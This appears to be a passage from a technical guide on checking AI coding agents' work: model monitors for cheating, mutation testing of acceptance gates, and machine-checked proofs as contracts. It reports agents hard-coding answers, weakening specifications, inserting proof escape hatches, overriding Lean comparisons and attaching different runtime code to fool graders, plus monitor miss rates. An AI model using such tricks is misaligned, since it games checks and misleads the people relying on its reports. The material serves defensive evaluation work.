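| Heuristics, 9 ambiguous puzzles | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

The 44.4% is only four of the nine ambiguous puzzles, but the difference from the unambiguous puzzles is large for all three agents. A contract that rejects correct answers leaves an agent little choice but to fail or hard-code answers, so fixing the contract may prevent more special-casing than adding tests would.

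Claude Code's 20.7% overstates how often a gate would have accepted a heuristic program, because 24 of those 30 programs failed the visible tests. Of the 70 programs it wrote for unambiguous puzzles that passed the visible tests, seven were hard-coded or heuristic. The held-out tests rejected four of the seven, but also rejected two legitimate programs that were too slow. The remaining three of the seven passed because the held-out cases came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps in coverage.

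### Review by a model

Gabor and colleagues also had models read each puzzle and the final program, without the tests, and judge whether the program was a hack. On the unambiguous puzzles, GPT-5 missed no hacks and wrongly flagged one program. It also cleared every honest program that had failed a held-out test. The held-out tests added very little to a judge this accurate. But only about four of the programs it judged on these puzzles were hard-coded. People also mainly reviewed programs that a judge or test had already flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not appear in the figures.

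Zhong and colleagues tested model review on many more cases, using cheats from ImpossibleBench. Their monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, read the full record of each agent's work under instructions to answer "cheating" if unsure. The two models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the single-function puzzles. On the tasks from large projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

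The difference probably comes from how much the monitor has to know. A puzzle's description states everything the function must do, so a branch that returns a wrong answer for one input has no innocent explanation. A bug report describes only part of a large project's behavior, and the change may involve several files. In the Django task described earlier, a monitor had to work out which of two database options should take priority before it could recognize that "backward compatibility" was a false excuse. EvilGenie's results on short puzzles are therefore weak evidence that model review will work on a whole repository.

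False alarms matter too, because most outputs are honest. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In those tests, GPT-5 gamed 2.3% of its tasks, and a model judge missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest work. At those rates, 1,000 outputs would include 23 hacks. The judge would catch 19 of them and flag about 45 honest outputs, so it is better to have a person review flagged work than to reject it automatically.

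Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can reduce random errors. If each verdict were independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five would be right 68% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the judge accepts the same false excuse every time. Shetty and Jain (2025) took a majority vote of repeated GPT-5 verdicts on GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up existing software, and labelled about 30% of solutions as hacks.

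A more reliable method is to require the reviewer to back up each suspected problem with a test. In Yao and colleagues' system, a model lists the task's requirements, looks for ones the program may have broken, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the agent's program fails it, and a second model confirms that the task requires the behavior being tested. Of 4,487 programs that had passed their original tests across five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one new test. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where the sample was only 28 programs. Many of these failures were oversights rather than attempts to game the tests, so 34.4% is not a cheating rate.

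Tests written before anyone had seen the programs found far fewer of these failures than the full review did. One existing method for strengthening test suites rejected 9.9% of the programs that the full review rejected, and Yao and colleagues' advance analysis of the tasks rejected 13.4%. The comparison favors the full review because its verdicts are the standard. Still, many errors depend on how a particular program works, which a test writer can't foresee.

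A cheaper version of the full review examined a few programs per task and reused the resulting tests on the rest. It found 72.4% of the failures at about 15% of the cost, but the full review had rejected only about half of the programs that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions.

Benchmarks come with a reference solution, but most contract writers don't have one. For a task like removing duplicates, a slow program of a few lines can serve as the reference. Where that isn't possible, a person should confirm the expected answer before a new test can reject anyone's work.

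## Testing a contract with deliberately broken work

A contract writer can test a gate before an agent has to pass it by running it on deliberately broken work. Programmers have checked their tests this way since the 1970s. They put a small fault into a copy of a program, called a mutant, and see whether any test fails. To test a gate, the writer usually alters the output of a step.

### Two error rates from one good file

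For the deduplication step, the writer first needs a correct clean file with 9,400 records, which a slow but simple program can produce. If the gate refuses this file, the contract is wrong and the writer should fix it before going further. The writer then makes two groups of copies. One group contains damaged files that the mailing step couldn't use. The other contains files with harmless changes, such as a different record order or extra spaces between fields. After labelling every copy "defective" or "correct", the writer runs the gate on all of them and calculates

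false-accept rate = defective copies accepted ÷ all defective copies

false-reject rate = correct copies refused ÷ all correct copies.

Suppose the gate accepts six of 40 defective copies and rejects one of 10 correct ones. Its false-accept rate is 15% and its false-reject rate is 10%. A single accuracy score would be misleading, because a gate that rejects everything would score 80% by classifying 40 of the 50 copies correctly. It is also easy to use the wrong denominator. Bhardwaj and colleagues once divided by all 271 of their mutants, including 62 correct ones, and so put the upper limit on their false-accept rate at 1.4% instead of 1.8%.

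People who write gates tend to know less about the good work their gates reject than about the bad work they let through. Before they built any mutants, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by reading their gates and trying inputs by hand. Four let bad work through, and three of those were already described in the gates' documentation. The other two caused gates to reject good work, and neither was documented. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a plausible reason for the difference is that people writing a check think about the bad work it should catch and can't document valid inputs they never thought of. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks of a coding benchmark, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

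This measurement may matter most for gates written by models. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write gates for existing benchmark tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, even the gates from their improved system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

They also tested the official gates of six benchmarks. For τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they ran the reference solution, an agent that does nothing, near-misses that skip one step or get one value slightly wrong, and correct solutions with a harmless extra step. They then deleted the gate's checks one at a time to see whether each deletion changed the verdict on at least one of these test cases. This last step is worth copying because it tests the set of mutants. If the writer removes the rule against repeated addresses and every verdict stays the same, the set doesn't contain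 a file whose only fault is a repeated address.

### Choosing the damage and fixing the labels

If the gate's author invents the defective copies, the author will think of the same failures that the gate was written to catch. A good result then mostly shows that the author was consistent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to avoid this in two ways. They generated most of their mutants with a program, and an automatic check stopped them from releasing the program if its code read a gate, ran one, or treated any task differently based on its name. They acknowledge that the program still isn't fully independent, since its writers had also written the gates and remembered them. The rest of the mutants were the evasive edits described earlier, which five coding agents had made without seeing the gates. There were only 38 of these, but they exposed 16 defects.

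Each mutant must be labeled as harmful or harmless before the gate runs, because people may be tempted to reclassify a mutant as harmless once it gets past the gate. Some mutants that get through are harmless. *MutDafny* (2025) applied mutation testing to programs with formal specifications and examined 284 mutants that the specifications had failed to reject. Of these, 77 revealed a weak specification, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 were unclear. Sorting them took a lot of manual work. Automating the job by discarding every mutant the gate accepts would remove all the false accepts, so the measured false-accept rate would be zero however bad the gate is.

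*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) uses a milder version. It discards mutants that a separate set of reference tests can't detect, as probably harmless. This doesn't force the result to zero, but it also discards any real fault the reference tests miss.

A label set in advance can still be wrong. One of the coding agents changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported that the invoice no longer matched the order. The gate correctly accepted the invoice, since the two numbers are equal. If Bhardwaj and colleagues had trusted the agent's label, they would have changed a correct gate so that it rejected valid invoices. They kept the case in their records and marked it as a labelling error.

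### What to break, from crude to subtle

The table shows four kinds of damage to the clean customer file. The last row assumes that each record also states whether the customer wants marketing email.

| Damage | Resulting file | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | No records | "Every record is valid" |
| Delete only the offending items | 8,800 records, because all the customers who signed up twice are gone | "At least one record" |
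| Keep the structure and remove the content | 9,400 records with the right addresses and blank names | "Every record has a name field" |
| Keep the wording and reverse the meaning | 9,400 records in which every "no" to marketing email is now "yes" | "Every record has a yes or no" |

Deleting everything is the easiest test to run, and it finds vacuous gates like the one for the ledger. Bhardwaj and colleagues' first program emptied the file or replaced its contents with blank space or filler text. All three changes destroy the whole output, so the label is almost always certain, but they all test essentially the same thing.

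Deleting only part of the work is harder to detect than deleting all of it. On 33 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined, the official gate rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted at least one near-miss. On those tasks, it caught only 53% of near-misses on average. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had the strongest official gates they examined, but on 36 of its 106 tasks, a solution still got full marks after they removed one block of changes. When they removed a single line instead, 50 tasks gave full marks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. They reported only the result for whole blocks.

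The third kind of damage removes the content but keeps the parts that a simple check looks for. A document keeps its headings but has no text under them, a data file keeps its keys but has empty values, and a program keeps its function signatures but the functions do nothing. Totals can also stay correct after this kind of damage. One gate in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark compared five totals from a data-processing task and gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer".

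Reversing the meaning of a sentence usually takes a person or a model, because a simple program can't interpret it. One of the coding agents kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation below it, and the gate accepted the agreement. Another gate searched data-processing terms for a required phrase and found it in a sentence that negated it.

In a pipeline, the writer should also damage the output of an early step and see whether any later gate rejects the work. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) did this for long tasks that span several applications. Of the 135 final checks it started with, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so a run could be wrong from the start and still pass if its results were consistent with each other. The researchers replaced such values with known correct ones. In the mutation test, the checks on later steps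 caught 4,711 mutations and the final checks caught 823, but 5,929 were not caught.

### No false accepts, then 14 out of 60

Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue contains 69 tasks in areas such as law, finance and software, each with its own gate. They had reviewed and released all of these gates before testing them with mutants. The tests led to 47 recorded defects:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
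| The gate accepted defective work | 20 |
| The gate still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate reported that it couldn't run when it should have refused the work | 11 |
| The gate refused correct work | 2 |

They classify all 47 as instances of vacuous satisfaction, which seems inconsistent with the two gates that refused correct work. The second row also suggests that some gates may appear more than once, so there may not be 47 faulty gates.

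After repairing the gates, they reran the mutants. Then, without changing the gates further, they tried the third kind of damage, which kept the work's structure but removed its content. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test of the repaired gates | Defective work accepted | Correct work refused |
|---|---|---|
| The original mutants | 0 of 209 (0% to 1.8%) | 0 of 62 (0% to 5.8%) |
| Mutants with a new kind of damage | 14 of 60, or 23.3% (14.4% to 35.4%) | 0 of 35 (0% to 9.9%) |

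The mutants in the first row are the ones that guided the repairs. Any gate that accepted one of them was repaired until it rejected that mutant. The zero therefore shows that the repairs worked on known failures, but it is little evidence about other failures. More mutants of the same kinds would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing this problem.

Ten of the 14 false accepts came from rules about every item in a collection that was now empty, such as "every dataset has an approved licence". Another came from a test suite that looped over records the damage had removed. The remaining three came from legal-document gates that accepted headings with no text. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already fixed this fault in the gate for operations manuals, but hadn't checked the other gates. Their original mutants couldn't reveal it, because emptying a file also removes the headings.

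At first the count was 21 of 67. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all 21 accepted mutants with the task requirements and found that seven were not defective. One task banned fixed-length pauses in tests, and emptying the functions removed the pauses, so the result met the requirement. Another required type annotations in function signatures, which emptying the functions left in place. Removing content is certain to break a requirement only if that content is needed to meet it. It doesn't break a ban on something or a rule that the remaining structure can satisfy.

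They removed the seven harmless mutants from both the numerator and the denominator, but they had reviewed only the mutants that the gates accepted. If any of the 46 refused mutants were also harmless, they are still in the denominator, so the true false-accept rate is higher than 23.3% and the gates made some false rejects. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests checkers for agents that operate computers, is stricter and counted a miss in one case even though the checker was right and the label was wrong. A better solution is to report the result under the original labels and then have people review a sample of accepted and refused mutants without seeing the verdicts.

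*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) uses deliberately broken work to test a gate that checks rebuilt scientific programs. After adjustment, the gate accepted none of 28,808 invalid mutants. The researchers then froze the gate and tried new kinds of damage on 100 of the tasks. It accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. Two people reviewed 200 of the cases blind, and their final judgments agreed with 98% of the labels.

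The rise was much smaller than in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test, probably because the gate compares every required field with a stored correct answer, whereas most of their gates check whether the output has certain properties. A contract writer without a stored answer should expect results closer to theirs.

The 23.3% applies only to the gates and mutants tested. One team picked the tasks, wrote the gates and designed the mutants, and real agents may make different mistakes. The comparison is still useful to a contract writer, because it suggests trying a different kind of damage once a gate rejects every mutant. *DafnyCert* (2026) did this with formal specifications. It looked at programs where *MutDafny*'s 40 kinds of change had found no weakness, worked out what each specification left open, and designed nine new kinds of change. Reading the specification first is a good way to find gaps,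 but it can't give an unbiased error rate.

### Missing work is a rejection

Sometimes a gate produces neither a pass nor a refusal, for example when it can't read a file because the file isn't valid JSON. The error looks the same whether the invalid file is the clean file or the schema. If it is the clean file, the agent wrote it and should try again. If it is the schema, which the agent isn't allowed to change, another attempt won't help and the run should stop.

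Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: pass, reject and "could not run". A gate may return the third only if someone called it incorrectly or if one of its protected files is missing or unreadable. Missing, empty or malformed work from the agent never counts as "could not run". The contract already lists the files that the agent may not write, so it is clear who is at fault.

Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their gate programs returned "could not run" for empty or malformed work. In use, this ended the run when the agent could have fixed its file. It also distorted the measurements, because 84 of 233 mutants, including every mutant for seven tasks, received no verdict and were not counted. The remaining results looked perfect because so many hard cases were missing.

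Their measuring program had a similar fault. It recognised only one type of gate, so 24 tasks with other types produced no results and weren't reported as errors. After they fixed it, coverage rose from 34 tasks to 57, and the newly measured gates included the one that accepted an empty ledger.

Missing verdicts can also reverse a comparison. Zhang, Bai and colleagues scored gates by their agreement with official verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On Terminal-Bench, the gates written by a coding agent called pi scored 0.671 on the cases they judged, the highest of any agent. But they gave no verdict on 67 of 189 cases, and counting those as errors reduced the score to 0.048. A report on a gate should therefore give the number of missing verdicts beside the two error rates.

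The same applies to a mutant that makes the gate run forever. The writer should set a time limit and record timeouts separately, since otherwise the endless run can be mistaken for a slow computer.

The three-verdict rule suits gates that work offline, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' do. A gate that checks for bounced emails may also fail because the mail server is down. The contract should list such an outage as another reason to stop, since it isn't the agent's fault and no protected file is missing. The agent must not be able to cause the outage.

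### How retries multiply a small error rate

A false-accept rate describes one defective output, but an agent that retries may show the gate several. If the gate wrongly accepts each defective attempt with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of m defective attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

If α is 5% and the agent gets ten attempts, this probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 1.8%, the upper limit from Bhardwaj and colleagues' first set of mutants, it would still be about 17%. They point out that two systems with the same agent and gate can report the same error rate even if one allows a single attempt and the other ten. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts alongside the error rate.

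The 40% applies when every attempt at the task is defective. If 30% of attempts are correct and the gate accepts all of those, the loop usually ends with a correct output and ends with a defective one about 10% of the time. The risk of accepting defective work is therefore greatest on tasks the agent can't do.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. They aren't if the agent keeps submitting the same faulty file, because a deterministic gate will reject it every time, so ten attempts are no riskier than one. In ImpossibleBench, too, extra submissions increased cheating far less than independent attempts would have.

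An agent that learns from each refusal can become more likely to get defective work accepted. Suppose the chance of a false accept starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points with each attempt. After ten defective attempts, the chance that the gate has accepted at least one is about 78%. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider such a rise likely but didn't have enough data to measure it. To check for one, a contract writer can log the attempt number with every verdict and later have someone review a sample of accepted outputs from early and late attempts.

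### Adding a model as a second judge

Some requirements, such as whether an email is polite, are hard to test with ordinary code. A model can judge them, and the safest arrangement is to accept an output only if it passes both the model and the deterministic gate. Any defective output accepted this way would also have passed the deterministic gate alone, so adding the model can't increase the number of defective outputs accepted from a given set, however bad its judgments are. But it can increase the number of correct outputs rejected.

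If either the gate or the judge can accept an output on its own, the effect is the opposite, because the judge can pass work that the deterministic gate refused. The table uses made-up error rates for both and assumes that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Defective outputs accepted | Correct outputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate alone | 5% | 2% |
| Model judge alone | 20% | 10% |
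| Both must accept (AND) | 1% | 11.8% |
| Either may accept (OR) | 24% | 0.2% |

If the errors aren't independent, the AND arrangement may accept more than 1% of defective outputs but never more than 5%, while the OR arrangement accepts at least 20%. If an agent persuades the judge with text written for that purpose, OR accepts the output, but AND still requires it to pass the deterministic gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software allows only AND.

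An OR condition can be just as harmful when no model is involved. In one of Zhang, Bai and colleagues' examples, an agent at a bank had to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. A generated gate accepted either a new record in the database or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer gave them. When the researchers removed the step that created the record, the gate still passed the run because the conversation satisfied the other condition.

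When a judge is combined with other checks by AND, correct work fails whenever the judge wrongly rejects it, and this can happen fairly often. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested the model judge used by MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, on 500 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 of them. On 72, it changed its verdict when they gave it exactly the same input twice.

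Refusing correct work can also undo some of AND's protection when the agent retries. In the earlier example, where 30% of attempts are correct and the gate accepts 5% of the rest, ten attempts end with a defective output about 10% of the time. Suppose the writer adds a judge that accepts every defective output but refuses half of the correct ones. The combined gate still accepts 5% of defective attempts, but the loop runs longer before a correct output passes, so the chance that it ends with a defective one rises to about 16%. Before adding a judge to a loop, the writer should run it on correct work as well as on mutants.

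## Machine-checked proofs as contracts

Mutants test a gate only against the kinds of damage that someone thought of. When a step delivers a program, the gate can also require a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its contract on every input the precondition allows.

Three proof systems come up repeatedly in research on AI agents. In Dafny, developers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. Verus adds similar conditions to Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. In both, an automatic solver looks for the proof. If it fails, the developer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that mathematicians also use. Its users build a proof step by step, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step.

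### What a proof rules out

Suppose the company asks for a proof that its deduplication program returns exactly one record for every address in the input. A program that special-cases a few sample files has no valid proof, because it breaks this postcondition on other files with duplicates.

Retries also become less risky, because a checker that works correctly never accepts a false proof, however many attempts it checks. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) relies on this when it takes a hundred or more outputs per task from a small model and counts the task as solved if Verus accepts any of them. But an accepted proof shows only that the program meets its specification, the formal statement of the contract. Lean accepted the program described earlier that always returned an empty list because the specification allowed it.

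A proof also guarantees nothing about properties the specification leaves out. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write and verify whole Lean projects. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code was correct, and the agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. If speed matters, the contract needs a separate limit on running time.

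The weak points are therefore the specification and whatever the checker accepts without proof. They matter more as agents get better at finding proofs. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of the tasks in *VERINA* in a single attempt. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 40 proof tasks taken from descriptions of distributed systems, and Claude Opus 5 solved every task in all three of its attempts. The task sets differ, so these figures don't measure a trend, but finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle on many tasks.

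### Three questions to ask about "verified" code

*Verified but Vacuous* separates three questions that a single verification rate combines: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

Its example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. A separate specification defines `MaxCorrect`, a predicate (a named condition that is either true or false). If the program has no postcondition, Dafny still accepts it as long as it passes basic checks, such as termination. The proof doesn't use `MaxCorrect`, however carefully someone wrote that predicate.

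The program can also refer to a predicate that is too weak. In Dafny, this might look as follows:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. The program always returns 0, which is not negative, so the proof succeeds even though the answer for the list 5, 3, 7 should be 7.

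A correct predicate requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, a program could return the largest number plus one, and without the second, it could return the first number in the list. The contract also needs a precondition that the list is not empty, because no program could meet the postcondition for an empty list.

To measure how often proofs refer to a specification, the researchers reran an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code that a program translates into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten programs for each problem in three collections of coding exercises.

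| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of the low figures. The model followed the prompt's worked example, which had no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and checks at run time. Most of the code was also good, since 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed that collection's ordinary tests. The 99.1% is misleading because readers may take "verified" to mean that someone has proved the code correct.

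*Verified but Vacuous* also warns that a missing reference alone doesn't show that a guarantee is empty. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" may be the whole requirement without naming any predicate, while a predicate that is always true would pass the reference check. The second-to-last row of the table is stronger evidence than the last, because a program with no postcondition promises nothing about its result. When the researchers first checked their own pipeline, they found that about 27% of the verified components lacked a reference, but they did not establish how many of those had an empty guarantee. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, so a contract writer could use it to choose which proofs a person should read.

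The third question remains open even when every proof passes the reference check. The researchers built a pipeline that enforces the check and translates the Dafny code into Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. A weak specification could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation, the test software or the expected answers.

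They also tested the specifications directly on the second benchmark. For each of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, they turned the postconditions into a program and ran it on correct and incorrect outputs. They also checked the preconditions. Only 535 (41%) passed every check. Since all of these programs had already passed their tests, most of the failures were probably in the specifications. Even when the current code is good, a bad contract could fail to catch errors in the next version.

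### How models write weak specifications

Trying a specification on examples reveals most of its faults. For example, one of the 189 Lean programming tasks in *VERINA* is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k = 2, the correct result is 1, 2, 4, 5. The reference postcondition has three parts, and each of the incorrect outputs below violates only one of them.

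| Output | Correct verdict | Part of the postcondition that it violates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | Accept | None |
| 1, 2, 4 | Reject | The result is one item shorter than the input |
| 2, 2, 4, 5 | Reject | Items before position k stay the same |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | Reject | Items after position k move one place to the left |

If a model's postcondition omits one part, it will accept the corresponding output, so the failed example also shows what to add. Examples can also test preconditions. Here k must be less than 5, the length of the list. A precondition that requires k to be less than 4 is too strict, because it rejects the valid input k = 4, which removes the last item. One that accepts the invalid input k = 5 is too loose.

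*VERINA* counts a specification as correct only if it is neither too strict nor too loose. In 2025, o3 wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the tasks in a single attempt, and models generally did worse on postconditions than on preconditions.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It illustrates the possible faults with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is missing. The examples use the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 unless the table shows a different one.

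| Fault in the specification | Example that exposes it | What the fault allows or prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | The list itself, which is valid but gets rejected | The program may do anything on lists with repeated numbers |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | The list 3, 2, 3, which is invalid but gets accepted | A correct search of sorted lists can't be proved |
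| The postcondition requires the number to be in the list | The answer −1 for 24, which is correct but gets rejected | An honest program fails |
| The postcondition accepts any position that holds the number | Position 3 for 20, which is wrong because the first is position 1 | A program that returns the wrong position passes |

The first and last faults weaken the contract, while the other two make honest work harder or impossible. *VERINA* and *Verus-SpecGym* use the word "sound" in opposite ways, so their published rates for preconditions are easy to misread. A sound precondition accepts every valid input in *VERINA*, but accepts only valid inputs in *Verus-SpecGym*.

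Agarwal and colleagues got many of their examples from the website's "hacks", which are inputs contestants submit to break each other's solutions. If the website marks a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the hack is valid and makes a contestant's program give a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. On average, each problem has 158 examples that a correct specification accepts and 76 that it rejects.

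| Model | Specifications that accept everything they should | Specifications that also reject everything they should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

A specification that is always true would get a perfect score in the first column, so no number of correct examples can reveal a vacuous contract. The agents could test their drafts on three samples, all of which a correct specification accepts. Those tests could not have shown that a draft was too weak.

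The three open-weight models in the comparison succeeded on only 21.5% to 25.5% of the problems, and many of their specifications contained syntax errors or didn't compile. A gate would catch those errors immediately, so they are less worrying than a specification that compiles but accepts wrong answers, which can stay in use for a long time. One such specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem required pairs without one.

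A model that can do a task can't always specify it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification, and found that it could solve 153 (82%) in Python. Model review wasn't a reliable substitute for examples either. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong. The comparison leaves out faults that the examples also missed, so it doesn't show how many errors remain after both checks.

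For the deduplication program, a contract writer can test the specification on the damaged and harmless copies of the clean file from the previous section. Agarwal and colleagues found that the first examples caught the most faults and that later examples increasingly caught the same ones, so a few examples of each kind are a reasonable start.

### A valid proof about a system that can't start

A specification can look right line by line and still describe something that never happens. Strelbytska and colleagues found an example in a published description of a protocol that servers use to elect a leader. The property to prove was that no two servers are ever leaders in the same term.

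The agent first refused to prove the property and offered a ten-step sequence of events that ended with two leaders. A second agent, acting as a reviewer, retraced the sequence and found that even its first step was impossible. With three or more servers, the description required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so the system could never leave its initial state. With two servers, a similar conflict prevented either one from becoming a candidate. The first agent then proved the property. The proof was valid, but it didn't establish anything about how the protocol handles elections, because under this description no group of two or more servers could elect anyone.

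Reading the property alone would not have revealed this. The same description falsely stated that a server eventually becomes leader. Requiring an example run in which the servers elect a leader would have exposed the mistake. This requirement is an existence obligation for a system's behaviour, and it serves the same purpose as witness runs in model checking.

An easier test is to submit an empty proof and see whether the checker accepts it. Strelbytska and colleagues set aside tasks where it did as trivial or vacuous. These made up 145 of the 6,070 tasks that a conventional program had translated into Verus (2.4%), and 1,235 of the 13,608 that a model had translated and judged provable (9.1%). Some may have been easy rather than vacuous, since the solver can prove simple facts without help. The election property needed a real proof, so this test would not have caught it.

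### Changing the task or faking the proof

Even with a good specification, an agent can make its job easier by changing the task or faking the proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports both in models learning to write Verus proofs, and small models were especially likely to cheat. Changing the specification was the most common method. In one program, the model deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, which turned them into preconditions that the function could assume instead of having to prove.

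The defence against an agent altering the specification is to parse the file before and after the agent's work and compare only the parts that state the task. A plain text comparison would also flag every change in spacing and every legitimate proof hint. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* computes a hash of each function's parsed specification and rejects the work if a hash has changed or a function is missing.

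The comparison also has to include the definitions that a specification uses. Otherwise the agent could leave the line that requires `MaxCorrect` unchanged but redefine `MaxCorrect` as "true". Strelbytska and colleagues use a tool called lynette, which compares definitions and executable code as well as preconditions and postconditions. The agent may add new definitions and proofs but may not delete or alter anything that states the problem. This suits tasks where the code already exists. If the agent has to write the code too, the gate needs to allow changes to the function body and keep the rest fixed.

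Faking the proof usually involves an escape hatch, a language feature that makes a proof checker accept a statement without proof. Verus has several, including `assume`, which adds a statement as a known fact. Escape hatches also have honest uses, such as when a developer needs to state how a piece of hardware behaves, which no proof about the software can establish.

A gate that banned every escape hatch would therefore reject projects that need them. Strelbytska and colleagues reject only those that appear in the agent's version but not in the original task. Their check ignores comments but covers the proofs, where lynette lets the agent write anything. It also catches escape hatches that the agent has renamed or hidden inside a macro, a shorthand that expands into other code.

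A few programs in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* used no such feature and instead entered an endless loop just before returning a result. Verus treated everything after the loop as proved because the program would never reach it, which is the gap in partial correctness described at the start. Verus now requires every loop to have a quantity that decreases on each pass, so a proof has to show that the loop ends.

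*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that without these filters, a model trained on its own accepted proofs tends to cheat more and more. A team that saves successful runs as training data or as examples for later agents should filter them first.

A search for known escape hatches can miss an unknown one. Lean allows a stricter check because it can list every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that a finished proof depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. The gate can then reject any proof that depends on an axiom outside an allowlist, even if the agent invented that axiom under a name nobody anticipated.

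### How Vero's grader combines the checks

Ye and colleagues use an allowlist as the second of three layers in Vero's grader. The benchmark has 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications, and an agent may write only inside marked regions. (It can also submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet.)

The first layer inserts those regions into a fresh copy of the project and discards everything else. If the agent has weakened a specification or deleted a theorem it was supposed to prove, this restores the original before grading starts. This is simpler than comparing two versions, because the grader doesn't have to decide which changes matter.

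The second layer rejects any proof that depends on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones and those the benchmark's maintainers have approved for the particular project. This rule catches unfinished proofs, since Lean treats its placeholder for a missing proof as an axiom. The layer rejected 368 proofs for depending on disallowed axioms.

Most of the 368 came from a legitimate Lean command that proves a claim about a limited number of cases by compiling a program and running it on all of them, so the 368 shouldn't be read as attempts to cheat. For instance, GPT-5.5 used the command to show that a 58-character encoding correctly converts each of its 58 values to a character and back. The claim is true, but anyone who accepts the proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. In that run, 28 of the project's 53 specifications failed for this reason. Anyone willing to trust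 the compiler could add the command's axiom to the allowlist. Either way, the contract should state which axioms it allows, so that an honest agent knows the rule before submitting a proof.

The third layer is necessary because code that an agent adds in Lean can change the meaning of text the agent never touched. Lean looks up what a symbol such as ≤ means for each type of data, and a new declaration can take priority over the standard one. If the new declaration makes every comparison true, a specification that requires a sorted list accepts any list. The project still compiles, and no new axiom appears.

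A rule-based filter flags declarations that ignore the values they are supposed to compare and declarations that override the standard library. If a declaration does only one of these, a language model reads the surrounding code and decides whether the declaration is legitimate. If it does both, the grader rejects it without calling the model. The grader therefore uses the model only for ambiguous cases, where the model can still make mistakes.

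Ye and colleagues found the most serious evasion while developing the benchmark. Lean lets a developer define a function one way for proofs and attach different code to run. In a shortest-path project, an agent defined the function as whatever answer the specification accepts, which made the proofs trivial, and attached a real algorithm as the code to run. The algorithm's results matched the reference program's on all 20,440 graphs the researchers generated.

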